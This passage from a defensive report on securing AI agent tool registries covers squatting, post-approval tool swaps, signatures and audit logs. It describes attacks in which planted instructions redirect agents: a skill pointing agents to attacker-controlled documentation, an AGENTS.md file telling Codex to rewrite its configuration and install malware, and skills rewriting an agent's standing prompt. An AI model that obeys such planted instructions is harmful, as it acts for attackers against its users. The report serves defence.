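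Web addresses can also change owners. The security firm OX Security examined 15,465 servers listed in five MCP registries and described the results in *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026). The servers used 5,095 different hostnames, and 2.3% of these, or about 117, no longer worked, but the registries had kept the listings.

Six hostnames were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year each, or at most $72 a year for all of them. A buyer would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server. If the server's namespace came from the same domain, the buyer could also publish new versions. OX Security describes this as a risk and does not report that anyone has done it.

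### Tools that change after approval

A tool can also turn malicious while its name and owner stay the same. Automatic updates then deliver the malicious version to everyone who has the old one. They can also deliver a repair, but not while the attacker controls what gets published.

Some clients ask the user to approve a tool once and then trust any later version of it. Forkast describes such a flaw, CVE-2025-54136, in the code editor Cursor. An attacker could add a harmless tool configuration to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace it with a malicious one.

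Li and colleagues propose tying each approval to a content hash, so that any change requires a new approval. Users would have to approve every update, and many would probably stop reading the requests. As a compromise, Li and colleagues suggest asking for approval only when a change passes a threshold. The threshold would have to depend on what the change does, not its length, because the attacker behind postmark-mcp, the fake email server, needed only one new line of code.

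Hashes also don't cover anything a tool fetches from elsewhere. Li and colleagues describe a test in which researchers at Air Security gained control of more than 26,000 agents through a skill whose own files were harmless. The skill sent agents to a documentation page that the researchers controlled. They put the harmful instructions on that page after the skill had passed review, so the skill's hash never changed. In a scan of 142,836 published skills, Air Security found that 12.5% referred to outside instructions that their owners could change in the same way.

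Remote MCP servers have the same weakness. A client can record a hash of the tool descriptions and ask the user for approval again when they change, but it cannot inspect the code that runs on the server.

### What stays on the user's machine

Uninstalling a malicious tool may not remove everything it added. Unit 42 found ClawHub skills that created a scheduled job on the user's computer. The job kept the attacker's connection alive after the user removed the skill.

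Other skills change the agent itself. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes malicious skills from ClawHub that gave the agent a new identity and used a helper program to rewrite its standing prompt, the instructions it reads in every session. Because the agent cannot distinguish the user's instructions in that prompt from the attacker's, it may keep following the attacker's in sessions that never use the skill.

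A malicious server can also persist through a project's settings files. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* explains that coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI read these files to find out which MCP servers to start. A server listed there would start again in later sessions, even if its registry entry had been removed.

An attack on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows how such a change could begin without a registry. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the firm had stopped a customer's agent from installing a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from a file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents treat files with this name as instructions, and this one included a command for the agent to rewrite its own configuration.

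Forever Security blocked the attack before any malicious code ran on the customer's machine. It then ran the original file in an isolated test environment, where Codex followed the instructions and ran the malware. The firm also showed that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without asking the user, although nobody knows how the customer's copy got there.

If an attack like this succeeds, deleting AGENTS.md does not restore the old configuration. Li and colleagues recommend checking an agent's instruction and settings files for unauthorised changes, or making them read-only unless the user confirms an edit. Existing agents could do both without a change to the skill format.

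### A removal procedure

Suppose the Invoice Auditor has been running in several companies for a month. The registry's staff can take the first three steps below, and each company has to take the other three. A company that learns of the fake should disconnect it immediately and start step 4 without waiting for the registry.

1. Withdraw publishing rights. Otherwise the attacker can upload the fake again while staff are removing it. *Technical Report* found bad actors republishing the same malicious skill under new names and new accounts. If the attacker used a stolen account, staff should cancel its tokens and return it to its owner, since a ban could also take down the owner's honest tools. If the attacker is a registry administrator, a colleague has to remove that role first.

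2. Block the entry. Staff should mark it as deleted, keep the name reserved and check everything else from the same publisher. They should also block the file hashes and server address, because a copy under another name may share them. Large aggregators need a direct message, since some may not check for deletions.

3. Notify the people who installed it. The official registry cannot easily do this, because anyone can read it without logging in and most users install through other catalogues. A public list of removed versions that software can read, as Bae and Yagemann propose for Go, would let companies check their own machines automatically.

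4. Revoke credentials. This includes every password, key and token that the tool could have read, as well as those the company gave it. Short-lived credentials may already have expired. The company should clean or rebuild the affected machines before putting new credentials on them, because a leftover scheduled job or setting could steal those too.

5. Undo policies. Somebody has to delete any access rule that was made for the tool, such as the one the rogue administrator added for the fake code scanner. If the rule stays, it could apply to the next tool that takes the same name.

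6. Inspect outputs. The company should list everything the tool read or changed since its first call. For the Invoice Auditor, that means comparing invoices and payments with the originals and warning suppliers whose bank details it saw. The company can correct a false record, but it cannot recall data that has already reached the attacker.

Restoring a backup can speed up the last step, but it can also bring the attack back. Matsuoka (2026) warns in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an ordinary rollback may restore hidden instructions along with the user's files. The backup should therefore predate the tool's installation, and someone should check the agent's memory, skills and settings before reconnecting it.

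## Who should be allowed to register a tool, and how should that be enforced?

In a company registry, no single person should be able to both list a tool and decide which agents may use it. A public registry can let anyone publish, as long as publishers can use only names they control and a stolen credential gives a thief as little access as possible. Neither rule ensures that a listed tool does what it claims, so a company with sensitive data also needs an allowlist, which limits its agents to the tools on the list.

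### From request to first call

Narajala and colleagues divide their proposed company registry into five services. One stores the approved tools and answers searches, and another stores the approved agents and their identities. The other three hold the access policies, issue temporary credentials and record events. The design follows the zero trust principle, under which the services check every request, even one from inside the company's network.

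Suppose a company wants its finance agent to use Norvale's invoice reader.

| Step | What happens | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A security team, two people or an automated check examines the tool | Anyone listing a tool on their own initiative |
| Tool registration | An administrator enters the tool's description, address, version and software components | Changes to the entry by anyone else |
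| Agent registration | An administrator gives the finance agent an identity and a list of tools it might use | Requests from unknown agents |
| Policy | An administrator sets what the agent may do with the tool, how often and at what hours | Use of the tool for other purposes |
| Search | The agent logs in and sees only tools that its policies might allow | Fakes that match the request but not the policy |
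| Access request | The services check the agent's identity, tool list and policy, and the tool's trust score | Calls to a tool the agent may not use |
| Credential | The agent receives a temporary credential for this tool and operation | Later or wider use of a stolen credential |
| First call | The agent calls the invoice reader, and the monitoring service has a record of each step | Use that leaves no trace |

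The filtered search would be a strong defence against crowding attacks such as ToolFlood, because the attacker would need someone to approve each fake and add it to the finance agent's permissions.

The temporary credential does less against squatting because it mainly protects tools from agents. A fake invoice reader would still receive the invoice, even though it could do little with a credential that works only for that tool.

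The registry also cannot stop an agent from connecting to an unregistered server. Norvale's genuine tool could refuse an agent without a credential, but an attacker's server would accept any agent. Narajala and colleagues suggest that clients check each server against the registry. The company would have to make its clients do this, or block unregistered addresses on its network.

Under central control, every new tool has to wait for an administrator, and a failure of the central services could cut all the company's agents off from their tools.

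### A trust score without a formula

A policy can require a minimum trust score each time an agent asks to use a tool. Narajala and colleagues' sample entry, for a program that summarises text, has a score of 92. They leave the formula for calculating the score, including its weights, to future work.

Suppose a company scores tools with its own formula. Each tool starts at 100 and loses 10 points for every known vulnerability in its components and 5 for being out of date. Norvale's invoice reader has two known vulnerabilities and is one version behind, so it scores 75. The fake Invoice Auditor, which an attacker built last week from current components, scores 100. A minimum score of 80 would block the genuine tool and admit the fake.

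If the company halves the penalty for a vulnerability, Norvale's tool rises to 85 and both tools pass. Changing the weights cannot solve the problem, because the score measures known flaws and maintenance, not honesty. A penalty for vendors with no track record would lower the Auditor's score, but it would also lower the score of every honest newcomer. The score is better suited to finding approved tools that need an update.

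### Splitting the administrator's job

An insider with administrator rights can pass every step in the table, because the same person registers the tool and the agents and edits the policy. A company can partly fix this by dividing the work among three people, so that one requests a tool, another approves it, and a third decides which agents may use it.

In the code-scanner attack described earlier, a rogue requester could still propose SecureCodeAnalyzerV2, but the approver could then ask why a scanner needs full access to every repository. A rogue approver would have to wait for someone else to propose a fake, and a rogue policy editor could only widen access to tools that others had approved.

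The software has to check that the requester and the approver are different people as well as that they have different roles, since one person with two roles could approve their own request. It also has to require approval for edits, as it does for new requests. Otherwise a requester could get a legitimate tool approved and then change its address.

As a hypothetical example of how much the split helps, suppose each account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, either through theft or because its owner is dishonest. If five administrators can each carry out the whole attack alone, the chance that at least one of their accounts is compromised that year is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%.

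Suppose the company has 20 requesters, five approvers and three policy editors, all different people. To list a fake tool, attackers need at least one requester (an 18.2% chance) and at least one approver (a 4.9% chance), so the chance of getting both is about 0.9%. If they also need a policy editor, the chance falls to about 0.03%.

These figures assume that the accounts are independent and that honest approvers catch every fake. But one phishing campaign can capture several accounts, and colleagues can plan an attack together. Careless approvers can also do as much damage as dishonest ones. If honest approvers miss half the fakes they see, the chance of a listed fake rises from 0.9% to nearly 10%.

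Splitting the roles doesn't prevent a requester, an approver and a policy editor from colluding to do everything the lone administrator could. Whoever assigns the roles can also give all three to one account, so assigning a role should require a second person too. A company with only two people can have one make requests and the other approve both the tool and its policy. An attacker would still have to control both accounts or deceive the approver.

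### What company products enforce

Products on sale in 2026 support this separation but don't always require it. AWS (2026) made its Agent Registry, a private catalogue of a company's agents, tools and skills, generally available on 31 August. A publisher submits an entry and a curator approves or rejects it, and the two actions have separate permissions. Manual review is the default, according to AWS's *ApprovalConfiguration*.

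AWS's *Concepts and terminology* states that an administrator can both create and approve registry entries, and that the curator is often the administrator. A sample policy in AWS's *Prerequisites* grants the rights to edit, submit and approve entries together. A company therefore gets two-person control only if it writes its permissions so that nobody can both create and approve entries. The administrators who manage those permissions could still remove that restriction.

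The software firm Solo.io has a similar exception in its registry. Its documentation page *Security* describes a setting that requires an administrator's approval before other users can create, change or delete an entry. The setting does not apply to administrators, so it would not stop a rogue one.

GitHub's allowlist for its Copilot assistant is easier to put under two-person control because it is a file in a code repository, where companies can require a colleague to review each change before it takes effect. Narajala and colleagues recommend the same approach, called policy as code, for their access rules. The repository's administrators may be able to switch off the review, so the company has to restrict that power too.

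### Tokens and second factors in open registries

A public registry can't have its staff interview every publisher. It can limit what each credential does, and package registries have more experience with this than tool registries. Cable and Steindler (2024), in *Principles for Package Repository Security*, set out four levels of maturity for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Level 0 means very little security. The higher levels include these rules for publishing rights:

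| Level | What the registry should offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tokens limited to particular packages |
| 2 | Separate roles for publishing and for managing other users |
| 3 | Short-lived tokens for automated release jobs |

A typical skill registry's publish token would not meet Level 1, because it covers every skill its owner has published. Even a short-lived token may last long enough for a thief to publish one malicious version.

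GitHub, which runs npm, has made npm credentials expire sooner. It revoked an older type of token in December 2025, and a developer who logs in now gets a two-hour session, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

Cable and Steindler also want registries to require a second factor, first for the most important packages and eventually for every maintainer. Automated release jobs make this difficult because a program cannot tap a security key. npm therefore let publishers create tokens that skip the second factor, which made those tokens valuable to thieves.

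GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes an alternative that became generally available in May. The release job uploads a new version to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Publishers can also restrict the job to uploading only to the queue, so an attacker who takes over the job can propose a malicious version but cannot release it.

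The approval may still be weak because npm lets maintainers approve their own uploads, so a dishonest publisher can approve their own malware. npm is also introducing batches in which one second-factor check approves up to 100 packages.

GitHub went further in July, announcing that tokens that bypass two-factor authentication would no longer be able to publish directly and could only add versions to the queue (The Hacker News (2026)).

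The right to publish should also be separate from the right to add maintainers. Suppose a thief steals a token for Norvale's invoice reader and uses it to make a second account a maintainer. When Norvale cancels the token, the thief can keep publishing from the second account. On npm, tokens that bypass two-factor authentication can no longer add maintainers, create new tokens or change who has access to a package (GitHub, *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026).

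None of these rules would stop a campaign like ClawHavoc, whose publishers used their own accounts.

### Reserved names and waiting periods

A registry can refuse names that resemble an existing publisher's, and it can block reuse of deleted tools' names. Cable and Steindler put steps against look-alike names at Level 1. At Level 2, they ask registries to stop anyone from reusing a deleted package's combination of name and version. Reserving the whole name is safer, because a registry that reserved only that combination would still let a stranger publish a higher version under the old name, and clients that update automatically might install it.

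Waiting periods can apply to an account or to a release. npm sometimes makes a high-impact account read-only for 72 hours, which gives the real owner time to notice if it has been stolen. During the hold, the owner cannot publish, manage tokens or change team membership, but everyone can still install the account's packages. GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026) explains that the hold is meant to stop thieves who change an account's email address, create a new token and publish malware.

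A registry could also hold back each new release for 72 hours. The cases described earlier suggest that this works only if someone inspects the release during the delay. The hold could have prevented every installation of the Paperclip attacker's Python packages, which researchers identified within hours. But it would only have postponed the attacks through the fake Paperclip skills and postmark-mcp, which went unnoticed for longer.

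Researchers would also need access to releases during the hold, or the delay would hide malware from the people most likely to find it. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, with extra review so that attackers cannot avoid the hold by labeling malware as urgent.

### Fresh approval for new powers

Approval should cover only what a tool can do when it is approved, and a tool that later asks for more should need new approval. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, warns that once a user has connected an MCP server, it can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone's approval. The agency cites a demonstration in which researchers built a server that gave a harmless description when the user installed it. After its second use, the server switched to malicious instructions that made the client expose the user's WhatsApp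 messages.

Suppose Norvale's invoice reader has permission to read PDF files, and a new version also needs permission to send email. The registry should hold that version until an approver agrees to it. It should do the same when an update adds permission to change files, access to another password, or a new address to which the tool sends data. An update that only corrects a spelling mistake should go through without approval.

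AWS chose a stricter rule for the preview of its registry. According to daily.dev, any update to an entry returned it to draft status, which the site considers a limitation. The rule helps security because an edited entry can't keep its old approval, though frequent approval requests may make approvers careless.

AWS also lets publishers keep an entry synchronised with a live MCP server. A company that uses this feature should test whether a change on the server triggers a new review.

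Approving tools based on their powers would not have caught postmark-mcp, because an email tool already has permission to send email. Approvers would have had to inspect the new code, or the company would have had to limit which addresses the tool could send to.

### Open publication or an allowlist

Open registries are fast and offer a wide choice. A developer with a new tool can reach users the same day, without knowing anyone at the registry. The alternative is a small catalogue like GitHub's catalogue of MCP servers. In *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*, GitHub asked developers to request inclusion by email. A small company such as Norvale might wait a long time for a place in such a catalogue, and users with unusual needs might find nothing suitable.

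With an allowlist, a company blocks every tool it hasn't approved, including fakes that nobody has discovered yet. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, names tool squatting as a risk and recommends an allowlist of tools and versions that the company checks regularly. The agencies also want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language. An approver could enforce this by rejecting descriptions that call a tool the best or most secure, the kind of wording that swayed models in Saha and colleagues' experiment.

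An allowlist needs a reliable way to identify tools. When a company uses GitHub's policy to restrict developers to a chosen registry, Copilot checks only the server's name or ID. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* warns that users can bypass this check by editing a configuration file. A developer could give an unapproved server the ID of Norvale's invoice reader, and Copilot would let it run.

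GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes a stronger method that GitHub released in August. A company can approve a remote server by its web address and a local server by the exact command that starts it. GitHub still allows matching by name, but only as a convenience. Copilot blocks any server whose configuration it cannot verify.

Even this method can fail. If the approved command doesn't specify a version, it may fetch whatever the publisher released last. GitHub also allows wildcards in web addresses, so a company that approves every address at a shared hosting service would admit any attacker who rents space there. Even when the address is exact, the company can't tell from it whether the server has changed.

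GitHub's allowlist also has limited coverage. At launch, it worked in the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line program and VS Code, so companies need separate controls for agents from other suppliers. The announcement covers only MCP servers. Xebia, a consultancy, found no GitHub setting that restricted which plugin marketplaces users of the command-line program could add, although GitHub may have added one since. The NSA recommends scanning the company's network for unauthorised MCP servers, which can find some that developers install to avoid the approval process.

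The NSA also advises organisations to run MCP servers locally and list them for internal use with the MCP Registry service. The official registry does not accept private servers, and Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter* states that the registry's code is not intended for use elsewhere, so a company needs other software that follows the same interface. Stacklok sells one such product, and GitHub gives instructions for using Microsoft's Azure API Center. Google Cloud also has a competing registry, according to daily.dev.

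A company can set different policies for different agents. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that tools for public data such as weather reports stay apart from those for financial or health records. AWS lets customers keep separate registries for development and live work, and offers automatic approval for development. Developers could then try the Invoice Auditor the same day, using made-up invoices on an isolated machine that holds no real passwords, while the finance agent could not use the tool until someone approved it.

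## How can a registry be held to account if its own staff are hostile?

Outsiders can hold a registry to account if they can check its records without relying on its staff. This requires an audit log with copies outside the registry's control, publishers who sign their own tools, and clients that refuse any tool that fails a check. These measures work well against an administrator who alters an existing tool, but much less well against one who registers a new fake, because there is no earlier, genuine version to compare it with.

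### What the audit log should record

In the company registry that Narajala and colleagues propose, a monitoring service logs when administrators register or change tools and agents, when agents search for tools or request access, and when the registry issues credentials. Their list doesn't include changes to access policies, although the rogue administrator they describe makes one. A fuller log would cover the events below and give the time and the responsible account in every record.

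| Event | What else to record |
|---|---|
| Registration | Hash of the new content, approver |
| Change | Hashes of the old and new content, approver |
| Deletion | Hash of the old content, reason, approver |
| Ownership transfer | Old and new owners, and proof that the old owner agreed |
| Policy change | Hashes of the old and new policy, agents affected, approver |
| Token issue | What the token permits and when it expires, but not the token itself |
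| Failed login | Account name tried, network address |

Suppose a private registry stores the program files of Norvale's invoice reader, and an administrator replaces them one night. The record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record number | 4182 |
| Time | Tuesday 17 November 2026, 02:10:44 UTC |
| Event | Change |
| Entry | com.norvale/invoices, version 2.4.0 |
| Actor | admin-07, login session 91c2 |
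| Approver | None |
| Old content hash | 7d1e…a904 |
| New content hash | c35b…18f2 |
| Hash of record 4181 | 5a90…e7d1 |

A reviewer could see without opening the files that the content changed while the version number stayed the same, and that nobody approved the change. The hashes don't show what changed, so the registry also has to keep the old files.

A registry with several servers should record which one handled each event, so that if an intruder takes over one server, auditors can find every event it processed. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its draft standard for a public directory of agents.

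### How outside copies expose an edited log

An administrator who can edit the log can delete an entry or put a colleague's name in it. Narajala and colleagues don't explain how to prevent this. Their design keeps the logs in the same storage layer as the tools and policies, often in a single type of database. They do suggest sending the logs to the company's security monitoring system, which would help if the registry's administrators couldn't change the copy there.

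Hash chaining makes edits easier to detect. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, so the hash of record n depends on all the earlier ones:

hash(n) = H(content of record n, hash(n − 1))

If the administrator changes the name in record 4182, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in record 4183. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

But the administrator can recalculate the hashes too. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) reports that hashing a kilobyte of data took less than a millionth of a second on an ordinary Apple processor. At that speed, the administrator could rehash an altered chain of a million short records in about a second, making it consistent from beginning to end.

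The remedy is to regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the registry. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is only 32 bytes long, yet it commits the registry to every record up to that point. If an outside firm receives it every hour, the administrator can secretly rewrite only the records added since the last copy was sent.

Large logs usually arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree, so that a client can check one record without downloading the rest. According to Courtney and colleagues, the proof for one record in a log of n records contains log₂(n) hashes, rounded up, so a log of a million records needs only 20 hashes per proof. The tree also allows a short proof that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

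Chaining can't reveal an action that never entered the log. Someone with direct access to the registry's storage could replace the invoice reader's files without creating a record. To catch this, an outside checker has to compare the files the registry supplies with the latest hashes in the log. The registry could also log what its staff do on the server. Sigsum, a project that develops public logs, lists detecting unexpected commands on a server as one use for such logs.

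### What two signatures prove

Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Narajala and colleagues suggest that the registry sign the tool information it gives to agents. This would stop an outsider from altering the information in transit, but a rogue administrator's fake entry would also carry the registry's signature.

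McCann proposes that every package have two signatures, one from its publisher and one from the registry. The publisher signs when packaging the tool. The registry then checks that signature, recalculates the hash of the files and confirms that the publisher may use the namespace. If everything matches, it signs a statement recording which checks it made and when it accepted the package.

| Signature | What it proves | What it leaves open |
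|---|---|---|
| Publisher's | The holder of the publisher's key approved exactly these files | Whether the files are safe |
| Registry's | The holder of the registry's key accepted the package under this name | Whether the registry really made the checks it lists |

McCann designed the scheme to counter dependency confusion, an attack on companies that use both a private and a public registry. The attacker publishes a package on the public registry with the same name as one of the company's private packages and a higher version number. The company's software may then fetch the attacker's package because it looks newer.

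To prevent this, the client pins the private registry's key. The client's settings list the registry's address, the namespaces the registry is responsible for and its fingerprint, which is the hash of its public key. The client requests packages in those namespaces only from that registry. It then checks both signatures, compares the registry's fingerprint with the pinned one and recalculates the hash of the files. If any check fails, it refuses the package. These checks took a few milliseconds at most in McCann's typical measurements, so speed is not a serious obstacle.

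The client accepts whatever fingerprint it receives on its first connection, so an attacker who intercepts that connection can make it pin the wrong key. If the registry later changes its key for a good reason, every client rejects its packages until someone updates the pinned fingerprint.

McCann compared the design with eight package systems: npm, Cargo for Rust, Hex.pm for Erlang and Elixir, PyPI, Go modules, Docker images, NuGet and Maven for Java. None had all four features of McCann's design: compulsory publisher signatures, a cryptographic identity for the registry, compulsory registry signatures and enforcement by the client. NuGet came closest, but its registry signatures are optional and its client doesn't require them by default. This result is unsurprising, since the criteria come from McCann's own design. The comparison is more useful for showing that even mature registries rarely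 give users proof of where a package came from.

The scheme's threat model excludes insiders with access to the registry's server and attackers who have stolen a signing key. McCann leaves both to other defences, such as access control and hardware that protects keys. The paper's proof that an attack has zero chance of success depends on this exclusion, so it doesn't apply to a rogue administrator.

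The publisher's signature could still limit what that administrator can do. Someone who controls only the registry's key can't sign a changed invoice reader as Norvale. But the client needs a trustworthy copy of Norvale's public key, and McCann's installation steps pin only the registry's key. If clients get publishers' keys from the registry, the administrator can replace Norvale's public key with their own and sign the changed files as Norvale.

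McCann's design also has no way to revoke a key. If someone steals Norvale's key, the registry has no procedure for telling customers to stop trusting packages signed with it.

### Requiring several people to sign

The Update Framework (TUF), a set of rules for distributing software updates safely, addresses part of this gap with threshold signatures. Clients accept an important statement only if a minimum number of separate keys have signed it. For example, a registry could give keys to five people and require three signatures on the list that matches each namespace to its publisher's key, so that one rogue administrator could not replace Norvale's key alone.

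If each key carries the same 1% yearly risk as the administrators' accounts in the earlier example, the chance that an attacker gets at least three of the five in a year is about 1 in 100,000. This again assumes that the keys are compromised independently, so no administrator should be able to reach all five. If three keyholders lose their keys, the registry can no longer change the list.

Three people can't sign thousands of new releases a day. The Update Framework's *Security* page recommends placing little trust in keys that are online or that software uses automatically, because they are the easiest to steal. This suggests that a tool registry should use the threshold for the list of publishers' keys, which rarely changes, and let each publisher sign its own releases. The framework also calls for fast replacement and revocation of stolen keys, and for trust that expires unless somebody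 renews it.

An administrator could offer customers an old version of Norvale's tool that has a known security flaw. An ordinary signature check would not catch it, because Norvale's signature would be genuine. Under TUF, a client refuses files older than those it has already seen, and expired metadata lets it recognise when somebody may be keeping updates from it.

### Public logs and the clients that check them

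A public log makes it harder to hide a change that hostile staff manage to make despite threshold signatures. Cox and Valsorda (2019) designed such a log for the Go programming language. The Go team at Google runs this log, called the checksum database, which lists the hash of every public version of every module. Anyone can read it, and the team can't remove or alter a record without leaving evidence.

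When a developer adds or updates a module, the Go command looks up its hash in the log and compares it with the download. It also checks that the log still contains everything it did at the last visit, and stops the build if it doesn't. The command also stops if the database doesn't respond, because an attacker could otherwise avoid the check by blocking the connection. By contrast, the official MCP Registry's code let entries through when an image host was busy.

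The check shows that everyone gets the same code for a given version, but not that the code is harmless. Even the module's author can't change a version after its hash is in the log.

A hostile log operator could show one victim a false copy of the log and everyone else the real one. The operator would have to keep the victim on the false copy permanently and never show it to anyone else. If the victim's computer ever received the real log, it would detect the conflict, and the operator's signatures on both would prove the deception. Developers can make this attack harder by reaching the log through another organisation's server.

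Cox and Valsorda considered using several independent servers and trusting the majority. They rejected the idea because it would cost more and because an attacker who secretly took over a majority would leave no evidence. They preferred a single log that outsiders could audit.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, runs a log called Rekor that covers more kinds of software. It records signing events, including which automated job signed a package and which code repository that job belonged to. PyPI and npm both support these signatures. Sigstore has released a second version of the log but kept the first as the default on its public service to avoid disrupting existing clients. McCann points out that Rekor shows who signed a package but not which registry distributed it.

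Public logs don't suit private company registries, where a rogue administrator has the most power. Looking up a private tool in a public log could reveal its name, so Cox and Valsorda let companies exclude private modules from the check. A company can instead run its own log and give only the latest hash to an outsider. The system can be small. Valsorda's published example code adds a log with outside witnesses to a small key server and stores the whole log in one directory.

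### An administrator swaps a file

In the earlier example of a private registry, Norvale releases version 2.4.0 of its invoice reader on Monday at 10:00. At 02:10 on Tuesday, the registry's administrator replaces the files with a version that also sends every invoice to an outside address, and the registry creates record 4182. The administrator then deletes that record, changes Monday's record to show the new hash and recalculates the chain.

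An outside firm receives the log's latest hash every hour. At 08:30, a department installs the invoice reader for the first time. At 09:00, another department, which already uses version 2.4.0, installs it on a new laptop. Here is who would notice the swap first if the registry had only one of these protections:

| Protection | Who notices | When |
|---|---|---|
| A log that the administrator can edit | Probably nobody, until someone investigates the stolen invoices | Unknown |
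| Hourly copies of the log's latest hash | The outside firm | 03:00 |
| A hash saved by each client at first installation | The department with the new laptop | 09:00 |
| Norvale's signature, with its key on a threshold-signed list | The department installing for the first time | 08:30 |
| An independent log that clients check | The department installing for the first time | 08:30 |

The outside firm notices because its 02:00 hash covered Monday's original record, and the 03:00 log no longer matches that hash. If the administrator had only deleted record 4182, the firm would have seen nothing wrong with the chain, because that record was newer than the firm's last copy. To notice a problem, the firm would have had to download the tool and compare it with Monday's hash.

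The firm detects the swap earliest, but it can't stop an installation unless the company acts on its warning. The last three protections block the changed files automatically. The saved hash protects only clients that installed the genuine version and recorded its hash, and many skill clients don't record hashes.

The administrator would do better to leave version 2.4.0 alone and publish the malicious files as version 2.4.1. A new version has no earlier hash to compare it with, so checking the saved hashes and the log would not reveal the attack. Requiring Norvale's signature would still block it, unless the administrator had also stolen Norvale's key.

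With the stolen key, the administrator could get 2.4.1 past every automatic check. Norvale could notice only by watching the log for releases it didn't make. If it checked every ten minutes, it would learn of the fake within ten minutes of the record appearing, though some clients might already have installed the fake. If Norvale never checked, nobody would see the clear evidence of the attack in the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes software that monitors Rekor on behalf of publishers and alerts them to unexpected uses of their identity.

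### What signatures and logs miss

A valid signature doesn't prove that a tool is genuine. The administrator could register the invented Invoice Auditor under a new publisher's name, with a new key. Both signatures would be valid, the log would be correct, and no honest publisher would see its name misused. The log would help mainly afterwards, because the administrator couldn't erase the evidence of who registered the tool and whether anyone approved it.

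Signatures also fail if an attacker wins over the person who holds the key. McCann cites xz-utils, a widely used open-source compression tool that was backdoored in 2024 after a campaign of several years to gain the maintainer's trust.

Neither method solves the problem of remote servers that change after registration. Courtney and colleagues require a new version number and a new registration for every change to an agent's software, but a squatter could make a change without reporting it. The monitors in their design compare an agent's published description with the hash in the log, so they would detect an edited description but not new behaviour behind the old one. The draft leaves proof of what a server is running to future work.

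### Which tool registries use these methods

By late 2026 several agent tool registries offered signatures, but far fewer kept a public log of their own entries. The official MCP Registry relies mainly on login and namespace checks. Its working group's charter lists logins, namespace ownership, moderation tools and user reports as the group's work on trust. The list doesn't include signed entries or a public log, though this doesn't rule out work on them elsewhere.

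Docker's catalogue of MCP servers goes further. Docker (2025) ties each server it builds to an exact version of the source code, and changing that version requires a change request, which leaves a record of approval. Docker signs the finished images, and users can check the signature and its record in a transparency log. The signature is Docker's, not the server developer's, so it doesn't protect users from someone inside Docker who controls the signing key. Docker's example command for checking signatures also fetches the public key from Docker's GitHub repository. Whoever controls that repository could replace the key, so a cautious customer would save a copy of it.

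The catalogue also lists servers that other developers build, and Docker doesn't control how they build them. For companies that want automatic checks, Docker offers a gateway that can verify an image's signature before using it.

Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* describes a registry that stores the expected signer of each server, including the code repository and the automated job that should have produced it. Stacklok's client can refuse any server image that doesn't match these details. But an insider who can edit the registry could change both the image and its expected signer, so a company would need to keep its own record of the signers it trusts.

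The chip maker NVIDIA signs the skills in its public catalogue and describes the signing as an experiment. The signature covers every file in a skill's folder, but users have to check it themselves. NVIDIA's example command for doing so ignores unsigned files, so it would probably miss a file added after signing. JFrog's *Agent Skills Registry*, a private registry product in beta, signs skills and produces signed evidence of its security scans.

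The domain-name company GoDaddy runs the clearest example of a public registration log. Its Agent Name Service follows the ANS design and accepts MCP servers as well as other agents. GoDaddy says a new registration becomes active once it has a log entry. According to GoDaddy's *Discover Verified*, each listing summarizes the proof that it is in the log and gives instructions to check that proof.

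Courtney and colleagues, one of whom works at GoDaddy, accept that the design's protection fails if the people who approve registrations collude with those who run the log. The design allows one company to do both jobs. Their main remedies are to publish the log's latest hash on an independent public ledger and to have several organisations run registries. The ledger would expose an operator who rewrote old records, but it would not detect a registration that was false when it was logged.

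## Can scanning or anomaly detection catch fake tools in time?

Scanning can catch many fake tools before anyone installs them, especially those that contain known malware. It often misses fakes that behave much as described or that fetch harmful code from elsewhere after the scan. Anomaly detection, which flags unusual activity in the registry, could catch some of these because it doesn't depend on what the tool contains, but no published study has measured how well it works in an agent registry. Both methods raise false alarms, which can easily outnumber correct ones because most new tools are legitimate.

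### Comparing a skill's claims with its behaviour

Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV) checks whether a skill does only what its publisher claims it does. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, applied it to 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry. All three work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI agents. *Trust No Skill* (2026), their summary for the company's research arm, Unit 42, advertises one of these products.

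The method uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as reading credentials, sending data over the network and running programs. Software and a language model first list the capabilities that the skill's description and settings declare. They then list the capabilities that appear in its code and instructions. If D is the declared set and A is the actual set, there are two kinds of mismatch:

- A \ D: capabilities the skill has but doesn't declare
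- D \ A: capabilities the skill declares but doesn't have

Undeclared capabilities are usually the more dangerous kind. For example, users of a weather skill would not expect it to read their saved passwords.

Wu and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 80% of the skills, so a registry could not reasonably block every skill with one. Their classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to causes such as poor documentation and 18.9% to hostile intent. It also identified 2,490 skills, or 5% of the total, with a suspicious chain of steps, such as reading a credential and then sending it out. Wu and colleagues recommend that registries review all of these skills, but did not run them to confirm that they were malicious.

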